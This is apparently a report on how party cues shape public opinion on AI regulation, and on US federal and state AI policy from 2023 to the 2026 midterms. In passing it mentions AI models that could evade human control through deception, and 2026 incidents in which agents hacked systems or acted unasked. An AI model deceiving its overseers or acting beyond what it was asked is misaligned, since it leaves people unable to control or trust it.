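Another possible explanation is that people who follow politics closely may hold more consistent sets of opinions and also be more likely to know the parties' positions. Interviewing the same people repeatedly gives better evidence because it shows which view a person held first, but events between interviews can still change both their party and their opinion. An experiment avoids this problem by randomly choosing who hears the leader's position.

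### How a cue experiment works

The standard design has four steps.

1. Researchers recruit voters and ask which party they prefer, before showing them anything that might affect the answer.
2. A computer randomly assigns each voter to a group.
3. Every group rates the same policy, but some groups first read that a party or leader supports or opposes it. This is the party cue.
4. The researchers subtract support in the group without a cue from support in each group with one.

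Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, including what they thought of the policy beforehand. Any difference between them that is too large to be due to chance must therefore come from the cue.

Imagine an experiment on a bill that would make the government test powerful AI models before release. The figures in this table are invented.

| Share supporting the bill | No cue | "The president supports it" | "The president opposes it" |
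|---|---|---|---|
| President's party | 50% | 62% | 40% |
| Other party | 70% | 64% | 74% |
| Gap between the parties | 20 points | 2 points | 34 points |

The president's support raises approval of the bill in his own party by 12 points. With 1,000 of the party's voters in each group, the margin of error for that difference is about 4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The gap between the parties in approval of the same bill is either 2 points or 34, depending only on what respondents read about the president.

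The difference in support does not show why people changed their views. Some may have done so out of loyalty to the president. Others may reason that a bill must be mild if a president who dislikes regulation supports it, which is sensible if they know little else about the bill.

### How strong cues are

Donald Trump has taken both liberal and conservative positions on several issues, so researchers could test whether his supporters follow him or their principles. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, Barber and Pope (2018) compared people who read his real liberal statements, people who read his real conservative statements and a control group. They used a representative sample of 1,300 Americans, according to BYU News' *Does political party trump ideology?*. People in the liberal group, for example, read that Trump supported a minimum wage above $10 an hour and were then asked whether they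 did too.

Many people moved towards whichever position they read that Trump held. Strong Republicans, Trump supporters, self-described conservatives and people who knew little about politics were the most likely to do so, even when the policy was liberal. This is hard to explain if they had chosen Trump for his policies. But if the three groups were equal in size, each had only about 430 people, so the estimates for smaller categories such as strong Republicans are less certain. Trump is also an unusually dominant leader, and voters might follow others less readily.

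Tappin and Hewitt, in *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*, measured how much party leaders' positions moved voters' opinions and how long the effect lasted. In January 2021 they asked American adults about five policies, including foreign aid and whether Congress should audit the Federal Reserve. For each policy, they randomly chose which respondents would see the positions of Trump and Obama, who were always on opposite sides. Seeing these positions moved opinion about half a point on a 1 to 7 scale towards the leader of the respondent's preferred party. Three days later, about half of that effect remained among the 773 people who completed both surveys.

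Tappin and Hewitt suspected that stating an opinion might fix it in people's minds, so they did not ask some respondents for theirs in the first survey. The effect lasted at least as well in that group. The estimated effect is probably somewhat high, however, because they chose policies on which earlier work had found at least moderate effects. Respondents also saw a leader they liked and one they disliked at the same time, so the half point combines movement toward one leader's position and away from the other's.

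A single follow-up is not enough to tell whether the remaining quarter of a point would have disappeared within a month. Tappin and Hewitt cite research on newspaper opinion articles in which about half the initial change lasted a month. Voters outside an experiment may also hear their leader's view many times, often with reasons, and this repetition could make up for the fading.

Voters who follow a party leader can still be receptive to arguments against his position. In *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023), Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand tested 48 messages containing arguments and evidence against the positions of Trump or Joe Biden on 24 issues. More than 5,000 people who had voted for either man in 2020 each gave an opinion on five issues, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Have we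 become too partisan to be swayed?* Before each answer, they saw their leader's position, the opposing message, both or neither.

The group that saw both the leader's position and an opposing argument lets researchers test whether loyalty makes people dismiss the argument. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader's support for a policy raises approval by 10 points and an argument against it lowers approval by 6. If people weigh the two separately, approval should rise by 4 points when they see both. If loyalty makes them dismiss the argument, it should rise by nearly 10. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand found that people weighed the two separately, across issues and demographic groups. The leader's position often had more influence than the argument, but it did not make people less receptive to the argument. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand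 (2023)*, independently reproduced the results and found that they held in several further checks.

Campaigners for AI rules could therefore persuade some Republicans even if the president opposed the rules. They might still lose support overall, since his opposition could turn more people against the rules than their argument persuaded.

Party cues seem to be weaker in ordinary news. Poli Sci Data's *Real News, Weak Party Cues* summarises a 2025 study by Rasmus Skytte, who took 70 real articles about political proposals and made a second version of each without the party cues. In experiments with 12,177 Americans, removing the cues mostly changed opinions about the proposals only modestly. Real articles contain more detail about a policy, and their cues can be subtle or ambiguous.

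Tappin and McKay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, tested part of that explanation in two large experiments. Giving people information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, but getting them to think harder did not. This suggests that a voter who knows only that a bill is about "AI safety" would rely heavily on who supports it, and that explaining which companies the bill covers and what they must do would reduce the party's influence.

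### Experiments about AI

No published experiment appears to have tested support for the same AI safety bill with and without a party's endorsement. Researchers have varied how they describe AI, which party misuses it and how trustworthy a chatbot seems. These experiments provide evidence about opinion on AI, but they do not measure how much knowing a party's position changes voters' support for AI rules.

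The largest of these experiments is about the economy. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They tested how competing political narratives about AI and automation affected which policies people wanted and whether they signed petitions on Change.org. The narratives shifted policy preferences in the expected directions, but they made people less willing to take political action and reduced support for the more extreme petitions.

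If this holds for AI safety, a party that turns the subject into a political argument might win agreement but lose activists, leaving fewer supporters ready to object if it dropped its commitment. Battiston and colleagues think their results help explain why politicians hesitate to give AI more prominence. But a narrative contains an argument as well as a political slant, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of an endorsement. People may also respond differently to warnings about loss of control than to claims about jobs.

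*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) comes closer to isolating the influence of party. This American experiment tested whether people discount bad news about their own party by having some respondents read about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates and others about those by Republicans. The researchers also asked respondents whether AI regulation should focus on safety or innovation, and whether governments should immediately pause the development and use of powerful AI. Among 1,477 respondents who strongly preferred Republicans to Democrats, 41% supported the pause.

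That design can show whether people judge AI more harshly when their opponents misuse it, but not whether they would support a halt because their own leader does. For example, a Republican angry about a Democratic campaign's fake video might want strict rules on AI even if every Republican leader opposed such rules.

Other researchers have varied the message without attributing it to a party. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, told a representative sample of 2,142 Americans about either good or bad effects of AI on the environment. The positive message lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies for adopting the technology. Opinion on AI rules can evidently change without a party cue, so some trends that look partisan could come from changes in what people hear about AI.

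Messages about catastrophe seem poor at moving people to act. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk communication for public mobilization* reports a test with 1,063 respondents, in which risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people and existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The centre is a think tank that wants more public engagement with AI governance, and it tested the messages itself, so an independent repeat would be useful. But the result suggests that a party looking for votes would talk about AI safety in the broad sense, and might neglect the risks its experts worry about most.

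How people see the source of a message also affects how persuasive it is. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans discuss a mistaken belief about economic policy with ChatGPT over three rounds. Describing the chatbot as politically biased made it less persuasive. Warnings about AI from scientists or company leaders might also become less persuasive once one party treats those people as opponents, though participants in this study did not discuss AI policy.

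At least one further experiment was due to finish in November 2026. Under the registered plan for *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, participants think about AI through different parts of their identity, then divide $100 between four organisations that deal with its economic and social consequences. The results could help explain why people attach AI to different political causes, but this experiment also does not vary who endorses a safety rule.

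### Why AI may be different

Most cue experiments give people a clear signal from their party, but Republicans have not had one on AI. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) describes how Republican leaders twice failed to attach a block on state AI laws to bills that Congress had to pass. A Republican who hears Trump praise AI and Senator Hawley attack its developers may follow either of them or ignore both. An experiment that mentions only Trump would probably overestimate how much the party as a whole can change opinion.

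How much voters follow party cues may also depend on how important the issue is to them. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?* discusses research by Hill and Huber in which people changed their positions after learning how the parties in Congress had voted, but gives reasons why cues might have less influence in some circumstances. Few voters treat AI as their main concern, so they may have little reason to resist a cue. That could change if an AI system seriously harmed them or people close to them.

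Respondents can also support a bill in a survey without paying for a regulator or losing access to a product they like. Battiston and colleagues found that policy opinions and petition signing diverged, which is a good reason for future experiments to measure what people do. A leader who changes survey answers but not votes or donations does little to protect or endanger a commitment.

### What would show that Republicans followed Trump

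Pew's figures measure concern about AI, so an experiment on support for a bill would not be enough to explain them. Researchers would need to use Pew's question and find that Trump's support for AI lowers concern among Republicans and raises it among Democrats. The effect would also have to last for weeks or build up through repeated messages.

The size of a cue's effect also limits how much of a change in opinion it can explain. Concern about AI among Republicans fell by 10 points between 2023 and 2026. If a cue from party leaders lowered concern by a lasting 6 points among those who heard it, and 60% of Republicans heard it, the cue would explain 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 points of the fall. Other causes would have to explain the remaining 6.4 points.

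Voters may also change their views on AI because their party has won power, rather than because they are following its leader. *Support for AI Development* (2024), which reports a daily survey series, found that Republicans became more supportive of AI development than Democrats in December 2024, a month after Trump's election victory. The study suggests that people may be more comfortable with powerful technology when their party controls the government, which would not require them to know what Trump thinks about AI. An experiment could separate the two explanations by telling one group Trump's view of AI, reminding another only that he is president, and mentioning neither to a third. If the first two groups gave the same answers, learning his view would have had no additional effect.

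Work and education may also contribute. Bloom and Makridis (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, attribute party differences in the use of AI mainly to people's jobs and related circumstances. They could not explain beliefs about losing jobs to AI this way. Those beliefs did not differ detectably between the parties through 2025, but a gap of 4.2 percentage points had appeared by the first quarter of 2026. Cue-taking or different news about jobs could have produced this gap.

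Many respondents already know where Trump stands, so telling them may change little even if he influenced them earlier. A version of Barber and Pope's design could reduce this problem. Researchers could truthfully tell one group of Republicans that Trump revoked Biden's AI order and another that he signed an accord in which companies agreed to outside audits. If support for safety rules fell in the first group and rose in the second, that would be good evidence that Republicans take cues from him on AI.

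Even then, the experiment would show only that Trump can move Republican opinion. To find out whether he did, researchers would need to interview the same people before and after he took his position, as in Lenz's work. They would group people by the party they preferred at the start, so that later switching would not affect the comparison. Otherwise, changes in party membership could produce the whole fall in concern if, out of every 100 Republicans, 10 worried people left and 10 unworried people replaced them. AI is unlikely to cause that much switching when so few voters rank it first, but people also change parties for other reasons. If concern fell more among Republicans who learned Trump's position between interviews than among similar Republicans who did not, cue-taking would be the better explanation.

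## The United States: from shared concern to federal reversal

In December 2023, weeks after President Biden signed his AI order, Donald Trump told a rally in Iowa that, if re-elected, he would cancel it on his first day and ban the use of AI to censor Americans (The Washington Times, 2024). Pew's survey that year found that Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats were, so it is not clear that Trump was repeating a view his voters already held.

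### What Biden ordered in October 2023

Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) set out eight principles. The first was that AI must be safe and secure. The others covered competition, workers, equity and civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and leadership abroad. The order was therefore a commitment on AI safety in both the narrow and the wide sense.

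The narrow part concerned "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Biden's examples of the danger were models that might help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception.

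Biden used the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry for national defence, to require reports to the government from developers of these models. The reports had to cover their training plans and security, who held the finished model, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws. Until the Commerce Department settled on a definition, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

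Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity above 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report them. At that rate, a cluster would take 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the reporting threshold for models. The government would therefore know where someone could train such a model before anyone did. But developers only had to report, and did not need permission to train or release a model, even if its tests went badly.

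The same order also contained commitments on which the parties had long disagreed. Biden wrote that AI policy must advance equity and civil rights, called for "rigorous regulation", and cited his earlier order on racial equity. Defense One (2024) reported that by July 2024 the order had led to measures including guidance on how federal agencies should use AI in areas such as benefits, and a rule applying non-discrimination requirements to AI in health programmes. A Republican who wanted the government to see the results of tests for whether AI could help make biological weapons could not support the order without accepting these commitments too.

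### The promise to repeal it

The Republican Party adopted Trump's pledge in its 2024 platform, which delegates approved on 15 July, according to Ballotpedia's *The Republican Party Platform, 2024*. In the text quoted by Defense One, the party promised to repeal a "dangerous" order that "hinders AI Innovation" and imposes "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology, and to support instead AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". GZERO Media noted that the platform did not explain how the order was harmful, and that Trump did not mention AI in his convention speech.

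Some conservatives objected to making the policy by executive order. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said in the institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters* that the White House "should not have tried to make AI laws by executive decree". Republicans could therefore oppose the order as a burden on business, as left-wing policy or as presidential overreach. None of these complaints was specifically about the tests for weapons and cyberattacks.

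### Two orders in four days

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda for revocation, and the AI order is the 59th. Trump gave diversity programmes, open borders, climate policy and inflation as his reasons for the whole list. He mentioned AI only in giving the title of Biden's order.

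Three days later, Trump gave reasons specific to AI in a second order (Federal Register, 2025). He wrote that AI systems must be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and made it national policy to sustain American "global AI dominance". He told his advisers to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind only what conflicted with the new policy. He also gave the budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda on the government's own use of AI, and his advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

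Eric Gastfriend, who runs the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Fortune (2025) that agencies had already stopped work on Biden's AI policies by then. He called the second order a "placeholder" until the administration had a full strategy. The administration had revoked Biden's order before issuing the second one, and explained why afterwards. In the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), however, officials credited the second order with the revocation and said Trump was keeping his promise to end "onerous and unnecessary government control".

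The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 outlasted both presidents' orders. Biden and Trump each defined AI by referring to the same section of it. CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, an online copy of part of the US Code, includes the act and a note recording that Trump revoked Biden's order. The act was harder to undo than Biden's order because it is a statute, but it also did much less, so Trump had less reason to try.

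### The institute under a new name

The federal AI Safety Institute survived the review but was renamed. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would become the "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation (Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (quoted in CIO Dive). The center stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which described it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI (NIST, 2025).

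Lutnick wanted the renamed institute's evaluations to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). Biden's order had covered all three, as well as models that evade human control. Lutnick did not mention that last risk, although his "such as" means the list may not have been meant as complete.

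Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the institute's core mission was continuing under another name because both parties supported it. Carvao (2025) called the renaming a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness. Both were partly right. In May 2026 the centre was still making voluntary agreements with developers to test models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. But by November it had stopped publishing its research, so outsiders could no longer judge the work.

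Its third name replaces "AI" with "Super Intelligence", which matches an order Trump signed on 29 September 2026. He told agencies to use the new term in websites, reports and other official documents that are not set by statute (STL.News, *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy*, 2026).

| Part of the 2023 order | What the Trump administration did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must report training and test results | Revoked the order that required it; in June 2026 offered voluntary early access to models instead | Ended as a duty |
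| Federal testing for cyber and biological dangers | Continued it in the renamed institute, through voluntary agreements | Kept in part |
| Guidance on agencies' own use of AI | Ordered the budget office to revise it | Kept in revised form |
| Equity and civil rights as an aim of AI policy | Replaced it with freedom from "ideological bias" | Ended |

### Why 99 senators voted against a moratorium

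With the federal duties gone, the main AI rules in the United States were state rules. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to limit these too by adding a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to Trump's tax and spending bill. The Senate's milder version would only have prevented states that regulated AI from using a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Two White House technology advisers, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, supported the measure, and it was the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025).

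Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, led the effort to pass the moratorium. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, first agreed with him on a compromise that would have shortened it to five years, as the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. She then withdrew and, with the Democrat Maria Cantwell, proposed deleting the moratorium. The Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July, during a 27-hour session of amendment votes, according to Inside Privacy. Cruz voted to delete his own plan, as MeriTalk noted. Only Thom Tillis, a Republican who was not seeking re-election, voted against the deletion.

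Senators agreed less than the 99-1 vote to strike the AI moratorium suggests. Cruz had been trying to save the moratorium until shortly before the vote, and once it was sure to lose, its supporters gained nothing by voting to keep it. Its opponents had different motives. Some Republicans valued their own states' AI laws and feared for popular internet grants, according to Axios (2025). More than 260 state legislators had asked Congress to reject the plan. Cantwell wanted to protect state consumer laws, but in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* she also looked forward to a federal framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership".

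A senator could therefore have voted with the 99 and still wanted Congress to override state laws in some other way. The vote created no AI rules. It left nearly 100 state AI laws in force and nearly 1,000 more under consideration, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, which was sympathetic to the moratorium. Trump signed the tax bill without the moratorium on 4 July.

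### The December 2025 order against state laws

A second attempt to pass a block through Congress also failed, and on 11 December 2025 Trump turned to an executive order. A president cannot cancel a state's law this way. Federal preemption has to rest on the Constitution, on a statute, or on powers that Congress has given to an agency. In the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14365* (2025), Trump therefore relied on lawsuits and money:

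- The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws. States that had them would lose access to part of their remaining federal broadband money.
- Other agencies had to consider giving some grants only to states that agreed not to pass or enforce such laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.
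- Trump's advisers had to draft a law for Congress, leaving alone state rules on child safety, data centre infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI.

The Justice Department created its task force in January 2026, but in May the National Law Review described the Commerce Department's list and the communications commission's work as stalled. The White House had published a four-page framework for legislation in March, but it imposed no duties and overrode no state law. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute said at an event described in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026) that Congress is "where preemption authority ultimately lies".

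### Testing, an accord and a task force in 2026

In May 2026 the administration considered a policy stricter than Biden's, after Anthropic previewed a model called Mythos that raised fears about how quickly attackers could exploit software flaws. According to the National Law Review, officials discussed requiring government clearance before companies released some frontier models. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines. Trump's order of 2 June kept an early government look at new models but made it voluntary and ruled out licensing.

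The hacking incidents that summer did not change how Trump spoke about the danger. He repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax" and blamed "negative forces" for raising them, according to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. But on 29 September he signed the voluntary White House accord with six companies. The companies promised to work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", and to have independent auditors assess whether their systems work as intended.

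That test is limited because an auditor would compare a model with its developer's intentions, so a dangerous ability the developer wanted would pass. The test does address the incidents of 2026, in which agents did things nobody had asked them to do.

Trump also said that day that he did not want to work with China's president, Xi Jinping, on governing AI, according to LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026). On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It is to consult consumers, religious organisations, public interest groups and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton said it had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and what the federal government should do. If counted from the announcement, that makes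 the report due at the start of February 2027. The force will also review how companies report hacks and other incidents, and suggest ways to improve the government's response using its existing powers.

### Bills from both parties

By mid-September 2026, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had published a 269-page discussion draft that was an explicit bargain between the parties. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes its terms.

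States would temporarily lose the power to regulate how developers build AI, but could still regulate how people use it. In return, companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that had trained the most powerful models would have to publish a safety plan and disclose the risks they had assessed before each release. Licensed independent auditors would check compliance every six months, with full access to records, staff and systems. A company that broke the rules could pay up to $1 million per violation per day.

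The draft applies to catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. A model would have to contribute to that harm by helping to develop a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack, or taking harmful action without meaningful human oversight. These are close to the dangers Biden listed in 2023, so a senior Republican was now proposing to write stronger duties on the same subject into statute.

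The draft would also give the federal institute a legal basis and $300 million over three years, or $100 million a year, about ten times its reported 2026 budget. Both the audits and the freeze on state laws would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. The federal safety duties would then lapse, but states would regain the power to replace them. A safety group still thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

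The bargain weakened after Democrats won both houses in November. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan began reworking the FRONTIER Act, a bill she had written with Obernolte, and might proceed without him. Her new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to help build new ones with little human involvement. It would override only state laws less strict than the federal one.

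That last change matters most to the states. Suppose federal law required an audit every six months and a state required one every three months. A federal maximum would override the state's rule, but Trahan's version would set only a minimum, so the state's rule would stand. Companies would still face different rules in different states, which is what supporters of preemption most want to avoid.

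Democrats will not be able to pass such a bill alone, because they will have 56 senators and ending debate on most bills takes 60 votes. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each house. With every member voting, that means 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would need votes from 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

Democrats also have to settle who is in charge of AI legislation. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House, had not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own authority. Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee of both houses. Disputes between committee chairs could stall a safety bill even if most Democrats supported it.

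### Where each party divides

Republicans who resist the administration do not agree on an alternative. Senator Hawley's proposal to make developers liable would add to federal law. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, defended his state's power to regulate, saying that "an executive order can't block states" (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Steve Bannon, once Trump's political adviser, criticised the administration's handling of the matter in a post that later disappeared from X. These men could unite to stop a moratorium, but DeSantis's argument for state power gives him no reason to support Hawley's liability rule or a federal regulator.

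Obernolte is closer to the administration because he accepts preemption, but he would require binding audits in exchange. Cruz sought preemption without any such duties in 2025. Even Republicans who agree on a single national rule can therefore disagree about how much it should require.

The widest gap among Democrats is over whether the most advanced AI should exist. Senator Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Congressman Casar want to prohibit superintelligence. Sanders would not accept a superintelligent system even if it passed an audit. Trahan would let companies keep building more powerful models as long as auditors could inspect them. Representative Don Beyer, who now helps chair the House's AI safety caucus, might also support a law centered on audits. In 2024 he praised Kamala Harris for balancing guardrails with American competitiveness, GZERO Media reported.

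Democrats were also divided over preemption. Trahan was willing to freeze some state laws when Republicans controlled Congress, while Governor Gavin Newsom of California accused Trump of trying to override laws that protect Americans from "unregulated AI technology". Trahan's later draft was closer to Newsom's position.

### The arguments for light and binding rules

Trump argued in December 2025 that American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" if the country is to win a race with its adversaries. He said that fifty sets of state rules would be hardest on start-ups, which have fewer lawyers. He also argued that some laws would make AI less truthful. Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, he said, might force models to give false answers to avoid treating protected groups differently. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think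 tank, warned of a patchwork of laws "that could disrupt innovation" at a critical time. On international competition, Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high".

The argument about start-ups is persuasive for laws that cover every business using AI, but much less so for duties on frontier models. Obernolte and Trahan would exempt any company with less than $500 million in revenue, and larger companies can afford to comply in several states. They might still release models more slowly, which is the effect that matters most to people worried about China.

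Supporters of binding rules answer that some dangers are too serious to leave to a company's discretion. In his 2023 order, Biden called for tests to find and reduce risks in AI systems "before they are put to use", and argued that this need not unduly reduce AI's benefits. Some business leaders also support binding rules. According to Lau and colleagues, a business group called the Leadership Now Project wants the law to require companies to report incidents, and wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of models that could cause a catastrophe. A voluntary accord does not provide either power over a company that declines to take part.

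Competition with China can also justify export controls. The same month that Trump cited the race with adversaries, his administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. In November the Republican speaker and the Democratic leader of the House both supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. Someone who wants the United States to stay ahead could therefore favour light rules for American developers and strict ones for exports. The harder problem for supporters of binding rules is that other countries may not adopt them, and Trump's refusal to work with Xi makes a shared limit less likely.

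### Which theory fits the American case

The early events fit Carmines and Stimson's view that party leaders divide before the public does. Trump took his position in 2023, his party adopted it in 2024, and Pew did not find Democrats more worried about AI than Republicans until 2025. But the theory does not explain why Senate Republicans voted down a moratorium that White House advisers and their own committee chairman had promoted.

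The "partisan triggers" that Jacobson and colleagues identified in state legislatures explain both events better. Biden put AI safety in the same document as racial equity and regulation, on which the parties already disagreed, and Trump responded by linking AI safety to free speech and left-wing bias. The moratorium instead made AI a question of state powers. This gave Republicans with state laws to defend a reason to vote with Democrats, even though they had not changed their minds about Biden's order.

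Theories of issue ownership explain this case less well. Republicans openly opposed Biden's commitment. Under Meguid's account of new parties, that opposition should have strengthened the Democrats' ownership of the issue, but polls in 2026 found no clear Democratic advantage. Under Egan's account, a party owns an issue only if it has passed major laws on it, and neither party had done so.

Partisan triggers are easy to find after the event, so this explanation should be tested by predicting future votes. If it is right, a bill limited to testing for cyberattack and biological weapons risks, without equity duties or preemption, should win votes from both parties. Trahan's new bill should lose more Republican votes over its treatment of state laws than over its safety duties. If Republicans reject both bills in similar numbers, a general dislike of regulation would be the simpler explanation.

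### Did the order fall because it was Biden's?

How Trump revoked Biden's order is good evidence that rivalry mattered. He promised to revoke it within weeks of Biden signing it, his party did not explain what was harmful about it, and he cancelled it in a list of 78 without giving an AI-related reason. His officials reviewed what agencies had done under the order only after he had cancelled it. They later kept some of the work, including tests for cyber and biological dangers, in a renamed institute.

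However, the list left out an order on AI infrastructure that Biden had signed on 14 January, although it included another signed two days later. Trump revoked the infrastructure order that July, when he issued his own on data centres, so its initial omission is only weak evidence against rivalry.

Trump's treatment of state laws is stronger evidence that he objected to the content of AI rules and not only to Biden's role in them. His December 2025 order raises the same two objections, burdens on innovation and ideological bias, against state laws that Biden had no part in. DeSantis opposed the order because it could apply to Republican states as well as Democratic ones. If Trump had wanted only to undo Biden's achievements, he would have had no reason to start that fight with his own party.

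In June 2026 Trump chose a voluntary scheme, although his officials had discussed a compulsory one and he could have introduced it as his own policy. This suggests that he objected to Biden's reporting duty because it compelled companies, and not only because it was Biden's. The decision comes closest to a direct test of his motives, but it is not conclusive, because companies may have lobbied against compulsion and Trump may have wanted to avoid looking as if he had copied Biden.

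Rivalry therefore does not fully explain why Trump revoked Biden's order; its content also mattered. Rivalry helps explain why he revoked the whole order at once instead of amending it, but his opposition to binding rules better explains why he had not replaced the duty to report nearly two years later. Trump could revoke the order without Congress because Biden had not acted by statute.

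## The 2026 US midterm elections as a test

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. They took at least seven Senate seats (in Iowa, Kansas, Maine, North Carolina, Ohio, South Carolina and Texas) and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans, as Franzen reported in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (2026). Many of the winners had campaigned against data centres, and a few had written AI laws. The election therefore offers some evidence on whether a candidate's position on AI changes votes and whether voters have begun to see AI as one party's issue.

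### Two networks and their money

Two rival networks of super PACs spent heavily to influence AI policy. A super PAC is a political fund that can raise and spend unlimited money but cannot give to candidates or coordinate with them.

Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million, as Stan reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors.

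Public First wants stricter oversight. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy, according to WYSU (2026). A spokesman said the group could use that money only to educate the public, not for political purposes, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Lieu. Public First Action had raised $80 million before the election, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

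Both networks accept some rules, such as protections for children online. They differ most over whether a federal law should override state rules, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. The spending and results in this table come from NDTV Profit, and Public First's total is self-reported.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
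| Aim | Stricter oversight of AI | Light federal rules that override state laws |
| Spending | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates who won seats in Congress | 10 of 17 (59%) | 41 of 48 (85%) |

Two of Leading the Future's races, including Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith's in Mississippi, had no declared winner when NDTV Profit published these figures. Depending on those results, the network's final score is between 41 and 43 out of 48, or 85% to 90%.

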